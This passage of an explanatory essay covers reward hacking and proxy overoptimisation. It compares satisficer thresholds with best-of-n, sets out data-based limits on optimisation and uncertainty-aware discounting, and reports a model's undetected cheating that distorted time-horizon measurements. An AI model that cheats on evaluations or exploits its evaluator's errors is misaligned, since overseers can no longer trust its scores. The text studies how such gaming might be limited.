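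With current models, it can be hard to decide what the gold score should be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. The calculation is based on whether the model succeeds at each task, so an undetected cheat can count as much as an honest solution. In June 2026, METR found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it scored cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust. An experimenter who used time horizon as the gold score could reach very different conclusions about the same limit on optimisation, depending on how they scored cheating.

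### From other limits to a threshold

These studies limit optimisation in different ways, and only some involve a threshold on a score.

| Work | What limits the optimisation | Does it use a threshold on the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Number of samples, length of training or a KL penalty | No |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Early stopping when the proxy rises too slowly | No, the threshold is on the rate of gain |
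| Huang and colleagues | A cap on how much more likely any answer can become | Partly, because it excludes low scores but still favours high ones |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Number of samples, or a more random choice among them | No |
| *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* | Minimum scores for secondary objectives | Yes, but not for the main objective |
| Pihlakas and colleagues | Targets stated in the model's instructions | Yes, in the goal |

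None of these studies tests a simple satisficer that draws answers at random until one reaches a set proxy score. Anyone with a pool of answers that have both proxy and gold scores could work out how well it would do by averaging the gold scores of the answers that reach the threshold.

In a hypothetical example similar to one by Khalaf and colleagues, an answer's true value equals its proxy percentile from 0 to 0.95, then falls steadily to 0 over the top 5%.

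| Selection method | KL divergence in nats | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 0 | 0.48 |
| Best of 6 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Best of 13 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| First answer in the top 20% | 1.61 | 0.78 |
| Best of 271 | 4.61 | 0.07 |
| First answer in the top 1% | 4.61 | 0.10 |

Best-of-*n* does best here at *n* = 6, but a satisficer with its threshold at the top 20% still does better. Best-of-*n* always picks the answer with the highest score among those drawn, so it favours the faulty top 5%, whereas the satisficer treats all answers above its threshold alike. A satisficer with its threshold at the top 1% fails almost as badly as best-of-271, because every answer it accepts is in the faulty region.

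The gold-score experiments found that moderate selection can beat both no selection and heavy selection. This should also hold for thresholds, and it fits Goldilocks' Law. The best amount of selection doesn't carry over from best-of-n to thresholds, even when both methods have the same divergence from the original distribution. Best-of-13 and a threshold at the top 20% have almost the same divergence, but the average true value is 0.66 for best-of-13 and 0.78 for the threshold.

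None of this applies to a search that doesn't draw from a fixed distribution. An evolutionary algorithm that stops at the same proxy score may find quite different plans, so a designer would need gold scores for the plans that the algorithm produces.

### Setting a limit without seeing the true score

The researchers can locate the peak in these experiments because they have the gold score. A developer usually doesn't have it, and so has to base the limit on something else.

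One option is to collect a limited number of true scores. HedgeTune needs them only once, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger language model or from a reward model that is too expensive for routine use. However, the stronger evaluator is also a proxy. A small sample also tends to miss rare errors. In the earlier example of one bad answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of including the bad one. Otherwise, the proxy looks perfect and the developer has no reason to limit the search.

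Another basis is the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as a choice among independent, normally distributed values, with only noisy comparisons to go on. If *σ* is the standard deviation of true values, *K* the permitted divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

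*σ* √(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds ln(*pM*), further optimisation can't raise this maximum, because the data don't contain enough information to identify better answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing *K* in line with ln(*pM*). If *pM* rises from 1,000 to a million, ln(*pM*) doubles from 6.9 to 13.8 nats, but the possible gain rises by only about 41%.

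They tested the effect of the amount of data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they found the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, one based on ln *M* explained 99.0%, and one based on √*M* explained 80.3%. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly establish √(ln *M*) over ln *M* for that proxy. The evidence for √(ln *M*) was stronger with the two larger proxies.

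The result gives developers a sensible way to adjust a limit when they collect more data, but it doesn't give them the first limit, because nobody knows *p* for a real system. The theory also identifies only where optimising the proxy stops helping, and doesn't show where it starts to cause harm. In the version of the model that reaches the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true value given the comparisons, so optimising it further never makes things worse. Real proxies are less accurate than this. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested their rule with human preferences or with a language model trained against the proxy.

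A developer could also look for signs that the proxy is unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several estimators and gives less weight to a reward when they disagree, or when human ratings of the same action vary. This doesn't require any true scores. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with other methods, though the experiments used simulated annotators instead of people. The method assumes that the estimators disagree more when their errors are larger. If they were all trained on the same mislabelled examples, they could agree and still be wrong.

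Developers may be able to optimise further if they collect fresh labels instead of setting a stricter limit. Gao and colleagues consider retraining the proxy at regular intervals on the system's latest answers. If *α* and *β* stayed the same at each stage, dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* stages would raise the final gold score by *βd* ln *k*, so two stages would add about 0.69*βd*. That assumption can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, and developers would have to pay for new judgements each time.

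Any limit on optimisation will sometimes reduce performance for no benefit. In the last table's example, the satisficer with a threshold at the top 20% averages 0.78 and best-of-271 averages 0.07. If the proxy had been accurate even at the highest scores, they would have averaged 0.90 and 0.996. The limit therefore lowers the average score by about 0.10 when the proxy is sound and raises it by about 0.71 when the proxy is faulty, so it improves performance on average if the chance of a faulty proxy is more than about 12%. That chance would have to be higher if the fault were milder or the threshold gave up more performance.

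### Competition with planners that don't stop

Even a worthwhile limit on optimisation might not last if competitors don't adopt one. Suppose two AI systems with equal abilities and resources compete economically, and only one searches for the highest-scoring plan it can find. The argument is that the other will lose, so developers who don't accept limits will displace those who do.

Turner thinks that a planner that searches all possible plans has to spend effort defending its evaluator against the plans best able to fool it. A planner that never explores most of those plans avoids the effort of finding and defending against them. Turner says that he usually considers about three plans at most, and that most of the effort goes into thinking of sensible ones.

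One critic replied that such a planner is still maximising, only over a smaller set of plans. People also consider few plans, yet they fall for scams and join cults. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does, and would come across dangerous ideas along the way. Turner accepts that some risk remains, but he expects a planner that understands its own weaknesses to avoid plans that exploit them.

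Turner seems right that extra search is wasteful when the proxy is unreliable at high scores, since all the extra search in best-of-271 leads to worse answers. If the evaluator is accurate, as when a program correctly checks a mathematical construction, there are no evaluator errors to guard against, and the planner that searches further should do better.

The outcome also depends on how customers choose between the systems. In the same example, best-of-271 reaches an average proxy percentile of 99.6, compared with 90 for the satisficer. Customers who could judge the answers themselves would choose the satisficer, but if they saw only the proxy scores they would choose best-of-271, and the satisficer's developer would be under pressure to raise the threshold.
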